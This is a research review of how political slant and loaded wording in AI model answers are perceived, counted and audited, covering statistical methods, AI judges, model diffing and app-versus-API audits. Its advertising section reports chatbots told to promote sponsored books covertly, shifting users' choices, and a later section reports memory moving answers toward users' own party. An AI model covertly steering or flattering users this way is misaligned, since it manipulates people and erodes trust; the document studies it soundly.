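Many readers see a political lean in assistants' answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed Americans anonymous answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and asked them to compare the answers' slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. Participants rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

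This is strong evidence about how the public sees these answers, but weaker evidence about what one user would notice. Each person made about 18 judgements, and the researchers pooled them. Even if individual readers recognised a lean only slightly more often than chance, it would be obvious across 180,126 judgements. The researchers also gave participants two answers to compare and asked them to look for slant.

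The ratings also don't show that wording was responsible for the perceived slant, since the answers could also differ in their arguments and in the facts they included. Adding an instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, but such an instruction can change the content as well as the wording. Showing readers the same answer with only its loaded words replaced would isolate the effect of wording.

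Many people recognise a chatbot's slant when it is strong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), most participants correctly perceived whether a fact-checking chatbot leaned left or right. But Feroz and Kunst cite an earlier study in which people identified the party a model was portraying only 46% of the time. Neither result concerns a model that states the same facts in slightly different words.

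### Advertising that looks like advice

Experiments on hidden advertising come closer to covert steering, because the chatbot serves a purpose that the user doesn't know about. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

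| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

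The researchers measured detection accuracy by asking people whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most of the low scores are zeros from people who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias in the chatbot that promoted books openly, and 14.6% in the one that hid its intent. Of the books named by those who did notice, 80.1% were sponsored for the open chatbot and 68.0% for the one that hid its intent.

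The published figures also imply that about 10% of people reported bias in the chatbot that described all the books neutrally. With that as the false-alarm rate, d′ was about 0.5 for open promotion and 0.25 for hidden promotion. These estimates are rough because the neutral chatbot did put sponsored books first, so some of the reports of bias were justified.

Asking people whether a chatbot is biased does not necessarily test what they noticed. In the labelled condition, accuracy was only 35.1% even though the word "Sponsored" was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the label without treating it as a sign that the chatbot's advice was biased. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study with 179 participants, similarly found that 49.15% noticed no advertisements in a chatbot's answers even when the answers included a disclosure. Without a disclosure, people found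 answers containing advertisements more credible than ordinary answers.

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional words far more often for sponsored books. But they also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book, tailored the pitch to the customer and added caveats about the alternatives. Caveats and flat descriptions of rival books predicted people's choices better than praise did. A single loaded word would presumably be harder to notice than this combination, but it would also sell fewer books. In the experiment, concealment cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%.

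### Why opponents notice more than supporters

A reader's politics affects which loaded words they notice. In Hinterreiter and colleagues' experiment, political agreement with a statement was the strongest predictor of missing its biased words. Similarly, in the co-writing experiments, people who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to doubt that it was balanced.

One likely reason is that a loaded word seems accurate to someone who shares the attitude behind it. A resident who thinks the mayor is stubborn has no reason to question the word "stubborn", while a supporter, who would have said "firm", notices the difference. People also have more reason to look for faults in a text that criticises their side.

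But people also see balanced text as biased against their side. Feroz and Kunst describe this hostile media effect as robust across topics, countries and kinds of media. If Ashby's newspaper gave the council and its critics equal space, both might complain that it favoured the other. Opponents of a slant may therefore resemble the suspicious reader described earlier, who has more hits and more false alarms but no better sensitivity. Hinterreiter and colleagues' result is less open to this objection than answers to a survey question, because false alarms lower d′.

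An assistant's reputation can also affect whether users see bias in it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both Democrats and Republicans then saw more bias in it, and it persuaded them less. This warning may have helped where those in the co-writing experiments did not because it said the assistant was biased against the reader's own side. If so, a warning would do little for readers whose side the wording favours, who are also the most likely to miss the skew.

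However, people can notice a slant that favours their own side. The Democrats in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study agreed that most models leaned their way. Comparing two answers may have helped them notice a slant they would have missed in one.

### Noticing that one's own view has moved

Users can't tell how much an answer's wording changed their opinion, because they can't observe the opinion they would have held after reading a neutral answer. Researchers estimate the difference by comparing groups who read different versions, which an individual can't do. A resident who thinks less of the council after reading about the library may remember the change clearly but attribute it to the facts rather than the wording.

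Noticing the slant doesn't seem to protect users from it. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, participants divided a city's spare funds before and after talking to a model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Across the study's tasks, participants who called their model biased showed no clear sign of being influenced less than the others.

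That comparison is weak, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Only about 100 people recognised the bias, and the researchers asked about it after the conversations, when anyone the model had persuaded might already have thought it fair. The models also mainly stressed different aspects of the budget, so the result may not apply to loaded words.

Learning about the steering afterwards has a modest effect. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their chosen book for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. After participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in all three promotion conditions. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels all along, which suggests they had not fully understood what the labels meant for their own choice.

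### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have changed only the labels in an assistant's answers and measured both what readers came to believe and whether they noticed. Feroz and Kunst's first experiment is the closest, because it changed only charged words and asked readers about bias. But it used news headlines, and it measured trust and openness to the writer's view instead of opinions on the issue. The synonyms also did not always keep the content the same. Other conservatives who compared the two versions said in 24% of their judgements that a factual claim had changed.

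Other studies change more than labels. The summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) shifted opinions in a sample of 2,004 people, but they stressed either benefits or harms, so they differed in content. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied how confident and detailed an AI's comments were. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people judged claims that a model had reworded to sound, for example, emotional or prestigious. The wording affected how often they accepted false claims but had no clear effect on true ones. However, an appeal to prestige adds more than a synonym does. *Framing the Narrative* did vary contested labels, but it varied them in the user's question and measured the model's position rather than a reader's.

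The missing experiment would not be hard to design. People would ask an assistant about the Ashby library and receive the same facts in soft, harsh or mixed wording. They would give their opinion of the council before answering questions about bias, so that those questions couldn't influence it. Then they would mark any loaded words, say which way the answer leaned and estimate how much it had changed their opinion. The mixed-wording group would provide the false-alarm rate. Testing whether people notice a pattern across answers would take longer, because each person would need to read dozens of answers about councils run by each party.

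The researchers could also highlight the loaded words for a randomly chosen half of the readers. If highlighting reduced the shift in opinion, that would show that noticing loaded words offers some protection. Fisher and colleagues could not establish this because they did not control which participants noticed the bias.

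## How to measure skewed wording in a large set of outputs

Unlike a single user, a researcher can collect thousands of an assistant's answers and have software count the words in seconds. Choosing a baseline for the counts is harder, as is telling a skew from chance or from a difference in subject matter. There is no standard procedure. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare sets of model outputs, notes that language has no agreed units of variation. Its participants judged similarity by reading the outputs, from a handful to hundreds of them.

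### Compared with what?

Human writing is the most familiar baseline. If newspapers use "slash" in 45% of their stories about council cuts and an assistant uses it in 60%, the assistant is harsher on councils than the press is. But this comparison treats the press as the standard, and the press has its own slants. The result also depends on whose writing is chosen as the baseline. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scores Reddit comments by how far their phrases match those of Democrats or Republicans in the 2021 Congressional Record. Zero on that scale is a balance between two parties' vocabularies in one year, so a loaded term that both parties used equally would count as neutral.

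A second model is a convenient baseline because it can answer the same prompts. Comparing the two models shows that they differ, but not which one is skewed, and it misses any skew they share. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can reveal drift, such as the rise of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers, but not a skew the earlier version already had.

With paired prompts, a researcher asks a model about the same council spending cut twice, changing only the party that runs the council. Any consistent difference in wording shows that the model treats the parties differently. But an assistant that writes "slash" about every council would pass this test, because it treats the parties alike. The two sides also have to be comparable. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan, which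 a fair writer might have good reasons to describe differently.

None of these baselines defines neutrality, and a model's apparent lean can change with the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions with those of 184 members of parliament, and found that the models agreed most with the left. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, however, they agreed most with the centrist parties. These results concern positions rather than words, but a word count depends on its baseline in the same way.

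### Counting within pairs of terms

In the simplest method, the researcher draws up a fixed list of word pairs, such as "slash" and "trim", before looking at any outputs. For each pair, the researcher takes the answers that use either word, finds the share that use the harsher one, and compares it with the same share in the baseline.

Both words have to refer to the same thing each time, which can be hard to ensure. In what they call a toy example in *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) searched for four words Democrats favoured, including "estate" and "wealthiest", and four Republicans favoured, including "death" and "flat", in American news stories from 1999 and 2000 that mentioned tax. The odds of a Democratic word rather than a Republican one were about 63% higher on National Public Radio than on Fox News.

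Of those eight words, only "estate" and "death" are competing names for the same thing, the tax on what people leave when they die. For that pair alone, the odds of "estate" were about 2.2 times as high on National Public Radio, based on the printed counts. But the search would also have counted a story that mentioned taxes and a death. A stricter count would include only the full phrases "estate tax" and "death tax". Similarly, a count of "slash" should exclude uses that refer to knife attacks.

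Counting answers is usually better than counting individual uses of a word. An answer that repeats "slash" nine times is closer to one choice than nine, and Yakura and colleagues counted documents in their study of chatbot vocabulary because repetition would have inflated their estimates. Researchers should also report how many answers used neither word in a pair. After the Associated Press banned "illegal immigrant", many stories stopped mentioning legal status, and a count of only the two competing terms would have missed that change.

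The number of answers a study needs depends on the size of the skew. For two shares p1 and p2, the usual approximation is

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Share of "slash", against a baseline of 50% | Independent answers needed in each group |
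|---|---|
| 52% | about 9,800 |
| 53% | about 4,350 |
| 60% | about 385 |
| 70% | about 90 |

"Independent" is an important condition. Suppose a researcher gets to 9,800 by asking each of 100 questions 98 times. Some questions invite "slash" whichever model answers them, so the 98 answers to one question resemble each other and each adds little. If m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, the effective sample size is

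n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, the 9,800 answers give about as much information as 916 independent ones. Asking the same 100 questions a million times each would not raise that above 1,000, so a researcher with a fixed budget should usually write more questions. Comparing both models' answers to each question recovers part of the lost precision, because a question that makes "slash" more likely does so for both.

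### Searching the whole vocabulary

A fixed word list finds only the skews that somebody thought to look for, so it would miss an unexpected word like "goblin". The alternative is to compare how often each word appears in two sets of text and see which words differ most.

The obvious ways of ranking words favor either very common words or very rare ones. Monroe and colleagues compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by the difference in their share of each party's speech, the Democratic list began with "to", and "the" dominated the Republican one, because very common words show the largest differences by chance. Deleting common grammatical words beforehand is a poor remedy because it would remove "her", which carries political meaning in a debate about abortion. Ranking by the ratio of the odds instead put rare words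 at the top. A Republican had 5.4 times a Democrat's odds of using "baby" and related forms, which is informative, but 7.4 times the odds of using "April".

Their solution has two parts. It adds some imaginary text to both sides, in which each word has its ordinary frequency, and it then divides each difference by its margin of uncertainty. Let y_A and y_B be the number of times a word appears in the two sets, n_A and n_B the total words in each, and a_0 the number of imaginary words added to each side. The word's share of the imaginary text comes from a larger background collection:

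a = a_0 × (the word's share of the background collection)

The difference in log-odds is then

δ = ln[(y_A + a) / (n_A + a_0 − y_A − a)] − ln[(y_B + a) / (n_B + a_0 − y_B − a)]

and its approximate variance and z-score are

variance = 1/(y_A + a) + 1/(y_B + a)

z = δ / √variance

Statisticians call the imaginary text an informative Dirichlet prior. It pulls the estimate for every word towards "no difference", most strongly when there is little real text to outweigh it.

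Suppose "slash" appears 60 times in 100,000 words about one party's councils and 30 times in 100,000 words about the other's. The researcher adds 10,000 imaginary words to each side, 10 of them "slash". Then

δ = ln(70 / 109,930) − ln(40 / 109,960) ≈ 0.56

The variance is 1/70 + 1/40, or about 0.039, so z is about 2.8. A rare word that appears three times on one side and never on the other, with one imaginary use added to each side, has a much larger δ of 1.39. But its z is only about 1.2, so it ranks well below "slash". Without the prior, its log-odds difference would be infinite.

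In the Senate speeches, the prior removed "the", "you" and "not" from the twenty most Republican words and added "infant", "brutal" and "brain". Researchers still use the formula. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a study of "slave" and "servant", applies it to Northern and Southern American newspapers from the nineteenth century. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) applies a version with a flat prior to model-written text and ranks each word by the lower of its z-scores on two benchmarks. This precaution takes little effort and is worth copying, because a word has to stand out on both benchmarks to rank high.

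The formula treats every word as an independent draw, which causes the same problem as treating repeated answers to one question as independent. If most of the 60 uses of "slash" came from a few answers, the variance would understate the uncertainty.

### Forty-seven false alarms

For a single word, a z-score of 2.8 is fairly convincing, because chance alone would produce a score that far from zero, in either direction, only about 0.5% of the time. But a researcher who tests 10,000 words should expect about 50 to pass that threshold even if the two sets don't differ at all, and could mistake those words for a real pattern.

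The strictest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 10,000 words and a 5% error rate, each word needs a probability below 0.000005, or a z-score above about 4.56, and "slash" falls short of that. Because the correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, it also misses many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the words a researcher reports. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k / 10,000. Every word up to that rank goes on the list. "Slash" would be on the list only if about 950 words had probabilities at least as low as its own, because 47 false alarms would then make up about 5% of the list.

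A fixed list avoids most of this. With ten pairs chosen in advance, even Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005, and a result as strong as the one for "slash" would pass. But a researcher who finds "slash" by searching 10,000 words can't then test it on the same answers as though it had been the only candidate. A better plan is to search the answers to half of the questions for suspicious words and test those words on the answers to the other half.

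### Guessing the side from one phrase

A list of words doesn't show how different two sets of text are overall. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured this for speeches in the US Congress by asking how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. The listener knows how often each party uses every phrase and starts out thinking the two parties equally likely. If Republicans use phrase j with probability R_j and Democrats with probability D_j, then on hearing it the listener thinks the speaker is a Republican with probability

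ρ_j = R_j / (R_j + D_j)

Partisanship is the probability that the listener assigns, on average, to the correct party:

π = ½ × Σ R_j × ρ_j + ½ × Σ D_j × (1 − ρ_j)

It is 0.5 when the parties speak identically and 1 when they have no phrases in common.

Suppose an assistant writes "slash" in 60% of its stories about one party's cuts and 40% of its stories about the other's, and "trim" in the rest. A reader who saw only the verb would, on average, assign the correct party a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. One word gives little evidence even with a 20-point skew, but a longer text gives more. For a one-minute speech in Congress, which contains about 33 phrases, this probability was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09.

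The simple way of calculating π seriously overstates differences in wording when samples are limited. Even if two assistants have identical habits, many phrases will appear only once, and so in only one assistant's text. The formula treats each of these phrases as certain evidence of which assistant wrote the text. Congress used 508,352 different two-word phrases, and the uncorrected measure implied that its language was no more partisan in recent years than in the past. Gentzkow and colleagues showed the error by assigning parties to speakers at random, which should have brought π to 0.5, but it stayed far higher. Even dropping 99% of the phrases, starting with the rarest, left a significant bias.

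One of their remedies is to score each speaker's phrases with values of ρ calculated from everyone else's speech, so that a speaker's own quirks can't count as evidence of party. Their preferred method adds a penalty that sets small differences between the parties to zero, and it accounts for characteristics such as the speaker's home state. Researchers studying an assistant could leave out one question at a time instead of one speaker, and shuffle the party labels as a check. They would also have to mask the names of parties, politicians and towns, or the measure would mostly detect those names.

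### When the topic differs

Two political parties may use different words because they talk about different topics. To account for this, Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases into 22 topics. They found that most of the recent rise in partisanship came from how the parties discussed the same topic, as with "death tax" and "estate tax". Monroe and colleagues also separated Senate speeches by topic before comparing words.

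Topics can also differ in ways that a label like "council cuts" hides. In this invented example, the assistant uses "slash" for 70% of deep cuts and 30% of shallow ones, whichever party is responsible:

| Party running the council | Stories about deep cuts | Stories about shallow cuts | Share with "slash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 750 | 250 | 60% |
| Party B | 250 | 750 | 40% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from Party A's councils making deeper cuts, although it looks like political skew. Collecting more stories would only make the researcher more confident in the mistaken belief that the wording is skewed.

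Paired prompts prevent this by giving the model the same cut under both parties. When the outputs are answers to real users' questions, the researcher can instead compare stories about cuts of similar depth, measured by something outside the text, such as the hours lost. Sorting the stories by how severe the cut sounds would hide the skew, because the word "slash" itself makes a cut sound severe.

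### Words that became too common

Sometimes the only available baseline is earlier text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method used to estimate Covid deaths, which compares total deaths with the number expected. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts and, for each of 26,657 words, extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that chatbots were used in writing at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts.

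Kobak and colleagues combined words to raise that minimum. The share of abstracts containing at least one of ten common marker words, such as "crucial" and "insights", was 13.4 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of 291 rarer words, the excess was 13.6 points. They also sorted the excess words by hand into content words and style words. In earlier years the excess words were mostly content words, such as "ebola" in 2015 and "pandemic" in 2020, but in 2024 nearly all of them were style words.

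The gap understates the use of AI because some people would have written "potential" anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. If H is the share of papers that would contain a marker word without AI, and O is the share that do contain it, then the share written with AI is at least

(O − H) / (1 − H)

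In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in the collection, against an expected 33%. The formula divides this 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts not expected to contain the word, which gives about 25%. Estimates using larger sets of words are that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance by that month.

The expected share becomes less reliable each year, as Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge, because people pick up chatbots' words or deliberately avoid them. Using recent newspapers as a human baseline for an assistant raises a related problem, since some of the articles may be partly machine-written.

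The method could flag a jump in "slash" in an assistant's answers after an update. But a real wave of council cuts would produce the same jump, and sorting words into style and content wouldn't show whether the update or the cuts caused it, because "slash" is partly both.

### Classifiers and AI judges

Word counts don't capture context. "Stubborn" counts the same in "the mayor was stubborn" and "critics called the mayor stubborn," although the assistant gives its own opinion only in the first. Counts also miss differences in word order. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that was well received but contained controversial claims. Reversing the two halves of that sentence makes the speaker look better or worse without changing the word counts.

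AI judges, the language models that labelled or rated texts in several of the studies above, can take account of both. For each pair of prompts, Phan and colleagues had a judge compare the two answers against a list of 38 rhetorical techniques and mark the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, GPT-5.5 itself scored 38.0% for consistency and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4%. Other judges ranked the models in the same order, but judges differ over how much asymmetry counts as bias, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The list of techniques also covers selective scepticism and emphasis, so a low score doesn't show that word choice is the cause.

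Judges also have their own leanings. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) asked three models to grade three test answers on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). On average, the left-leaning answer scored 50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3, but the balanced one scored 15.5. Most of the assistants they then tested scored between 19 and 39, so much of their apparent lean could come from the judges. However, the balanced answer may itself have leaned left, and one answer is weak evidence for adjusting a scale.

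If a judge shifted every score by the same amount, the shift would cancel out when comparing two answers. But the balanced answer scored about 35 points from the left-leaning one and 78 from the right-leaning one, which suggests that the judges stretched one side of the scale, unless the right-leaning answer was much more extreme. The three judges agreed closely with each other in the main tests, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

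Comparing the judges' scores with people's ratings is a better check, though agreement is often only moderate. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three AI judges correlated at 0.626 with the average from three volunteers across 100 answers, so the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings. This was a hard test because the answers came from the condition where the judges agreed with each other least. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), the judge differed from a human about as much as two humans differed from each other.

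The choice of judge can change a study's main result. In *Framing the Narrative*, the share of free-text answers that switched sides when the question's wording changed ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, took reasonable precautions with its judge, Claude Opus 4.5. The study tested no other model from Anthropic, the judge's developer. A second judge from another company also scored every pair of answers. Both judges scored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, which made little difference, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. In a study of vocabulary, researchers could also give the judge the two Ashby reports, which differ in only four words, and check whether it notices the differences.

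### Automatic comparison of two models

Since late 2025, several groups have automated the search for differences between models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two approaches on answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups the ones that recur. The second runs the answers through another model, uses a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into more interpretable features, and picks out the features that differ most.

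Both approaches detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The first approach described the change as using tables to organise information, while the second identified the vertical bars and hyphens that draw them. Because the second approach picks up individual characters and words, it should be better for finding skewed wording, though Kempf and colleagues did not test it on political vocabulary.

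*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) added the statistical safeguards. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another then scores new answers for that difference without being told which model wrote them, and the researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select which proposals to keep. They use all the answers to a given prompt either to find differences or to test them, never both. When they added an instruction giving a model one of 36 personas, the method identified the persona in every run, even from prompts on unrelated subjects.

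Unlike a persona, which changes nearly every sentence, a lexical skew may change one word in a few answers. Pope and colleagues measure each difference between two models by the chance that an answer from one scores higher on it than an answer from the other. They split ties evenly, so 0.5 means no difference. In their tests on real changes to models, the weakest differences that passed typically scored around 0.6. If one model used "slash" in 60% of relevant answers and another in 40%, the difference would just reach that level. A rise from 50% to 53% would score 0.515, which their method would almost certainly miss without far more answers.

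These methods also can't find a habit that the prompts don't bring out. Kempf and colleagues tried both of theirs on a model whose developers had trained it to assume its user was a woman. Neither method found this habit, because few of the 1,000 prompts brought it out. Similarly, a random sample of users' questions would probably contain very few about council budgets, so it could miss skewed wording on that topic.

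## How an assistant in public use can be checked

Every method of counting words needs a set of outputs, and the easiest to collect are often not the ones users see. The ChatGPT app adds the company's instructions, and perhaps notes from earlier conversations, to what a user types. Researchers mostly use the application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model without the app. Normally only the company can read its users' conversations. It also holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, though some developers publish theirs.

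| Access | Who has it | Skew it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Anyone, within usage limits | Wording in the product itself, hidden instructions included | Answers to users with other histories, and small skews, because collection is slow |
| API | Anyone who pays | Small differences between paired prompts, over thousands of answers | The app's instructions, memory and choice of model |
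| Conversation logs | The company, and researchers who get them from it or from users | Wording across real questions and real groups of users | What the assistant would have told someone else who asked the same thing |
| Weights | The company, or anyone if the model is open-weight | The exact probability of each word after a given text | What the app adds, and what people actually ask |

### The app and the API

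In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface, within seconds of each other. The nine tests included measures of general ability, social bias and flattery of the user. On average, the API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and repeated API answers agreed with each other slightly more often. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the sampling settings did not reliably close the gap.

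Some of that gap may come from comparing different models, because companies don't disclose which version answers each request in the app. None of the tests counted loaded words, so the size of any gap in vocabulary is unknown. The app and the API can also draw on different sources. For product recommendations, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT's app relied mostly on editorial and review sites, while its API relied more on manufacturers and brands. An assistant that searches the web may pick up some of its sources' vocabulary.

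In October 2026, the design and research studio Convovo used the API to ask GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race, and told them not to hedge. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038. Headlines gave these results as 97% and 92%, percentages that exclude more than 300 refusals by each model. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

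Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to applying the 97% figure to the app. But other companies build products on the API, and an app that refuses to name a candidate could still describe the candidates in words that favour one of them. The API results also depended heavily on the set-up. When Convovo turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

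Collecting answers through an app avoids these doubts but takes longer. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, the 9,800 answers needed to detect a two-point skew would take about eight days for each group.

### An audit through users' own accounts

Just before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University tested ChatGPT through real users' accounts (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Between 31 October and 3 November, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Participants first gave their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts and recorded the answers.

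The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about where the candidates stood on an issue such as corporate corruption, or how tariffs had affected the country. Others were requests for local election news or for voting advice, such as advice for a Texan who cared most about the cost of living. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide personal details.

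Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers to a question together, in random order, without knowing which ones had used memory. ChatGPT rarely words an answer the same way twice, so two answers can get different ratings even when memory plays no part. The researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

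memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers without memory

The memory effect was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The project describes this as more partisan slant in personalised answers, but a gap in ratings shows only that the slant differed. In one of its examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. This change adds to the gap even though it made the answer more balanced.

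The second result is more informative because it shows which way the answers moved. With memory on, they moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05), or about 0.08 points. The average would be about the same if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the rest did not move. A few moved much further. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with it on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on.

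*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that memory changed the slant of answers most on questions about news. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or cited sources between answers with and without memory, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. That counts against word choice as the main cause, although a general measure of tone could miss a change from "said" to "claimed". Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

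The results are preliminary. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a later posting of the same audit, repeats the main figures and also calls them preliminary. People who let an extension use their account may not be typical users. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, which kept the questions constant but excluded any influence from the users' own vocabulary.

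### Why a clean account is not enough

Many auditors open new accounts with memory off, as Wang and colleagues did, so that old conversations can't affect the results. This shows what the assistant tells a person it knows almost nothing about. In the Princeton audit, memory shifted answers for Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, and a clean account would not have shown either shift.

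Auditors can imitate different users by adding personal details to the prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that models' answers about elections tended to shift when the user wrote "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". But auditors can't use an invented profile to learn which details a system has stored about real people, or how it uses them. ChatGPT's memory, for example, draws on earlier conversations even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything, and may infer a user's politics from remarks about a job.

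Even with memory off, models can often still access the user's name, approximate location and usage data, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. Comparing answers with memory on and off may therefore understate the full effect of personalisation.

However, a skew in one word is hard to detect from real accounts. Detecting even a ten-percentage-point gap takes about 385 independent answers per group, and 160 people asking about many subjects would not produce enough.

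### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, also graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The grading covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason.

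The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Neutral prompts produced little bias and charged prompts a moderate amount, with charged liberal prompts producing the most. Two of the faults scored partly concern wording, since dismissing a user can include putting the user's phrase in scare quotes, and amplifying a view can include using charged language. But the test doesn't score the choice between terms such as "trim" and "slash", and it excludes answers that use web search.

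Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, such as requests to argue for the Republican and then the Democratic approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The main score, even-handedness, is high when both answers in a pair show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Separate scores measure how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

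| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

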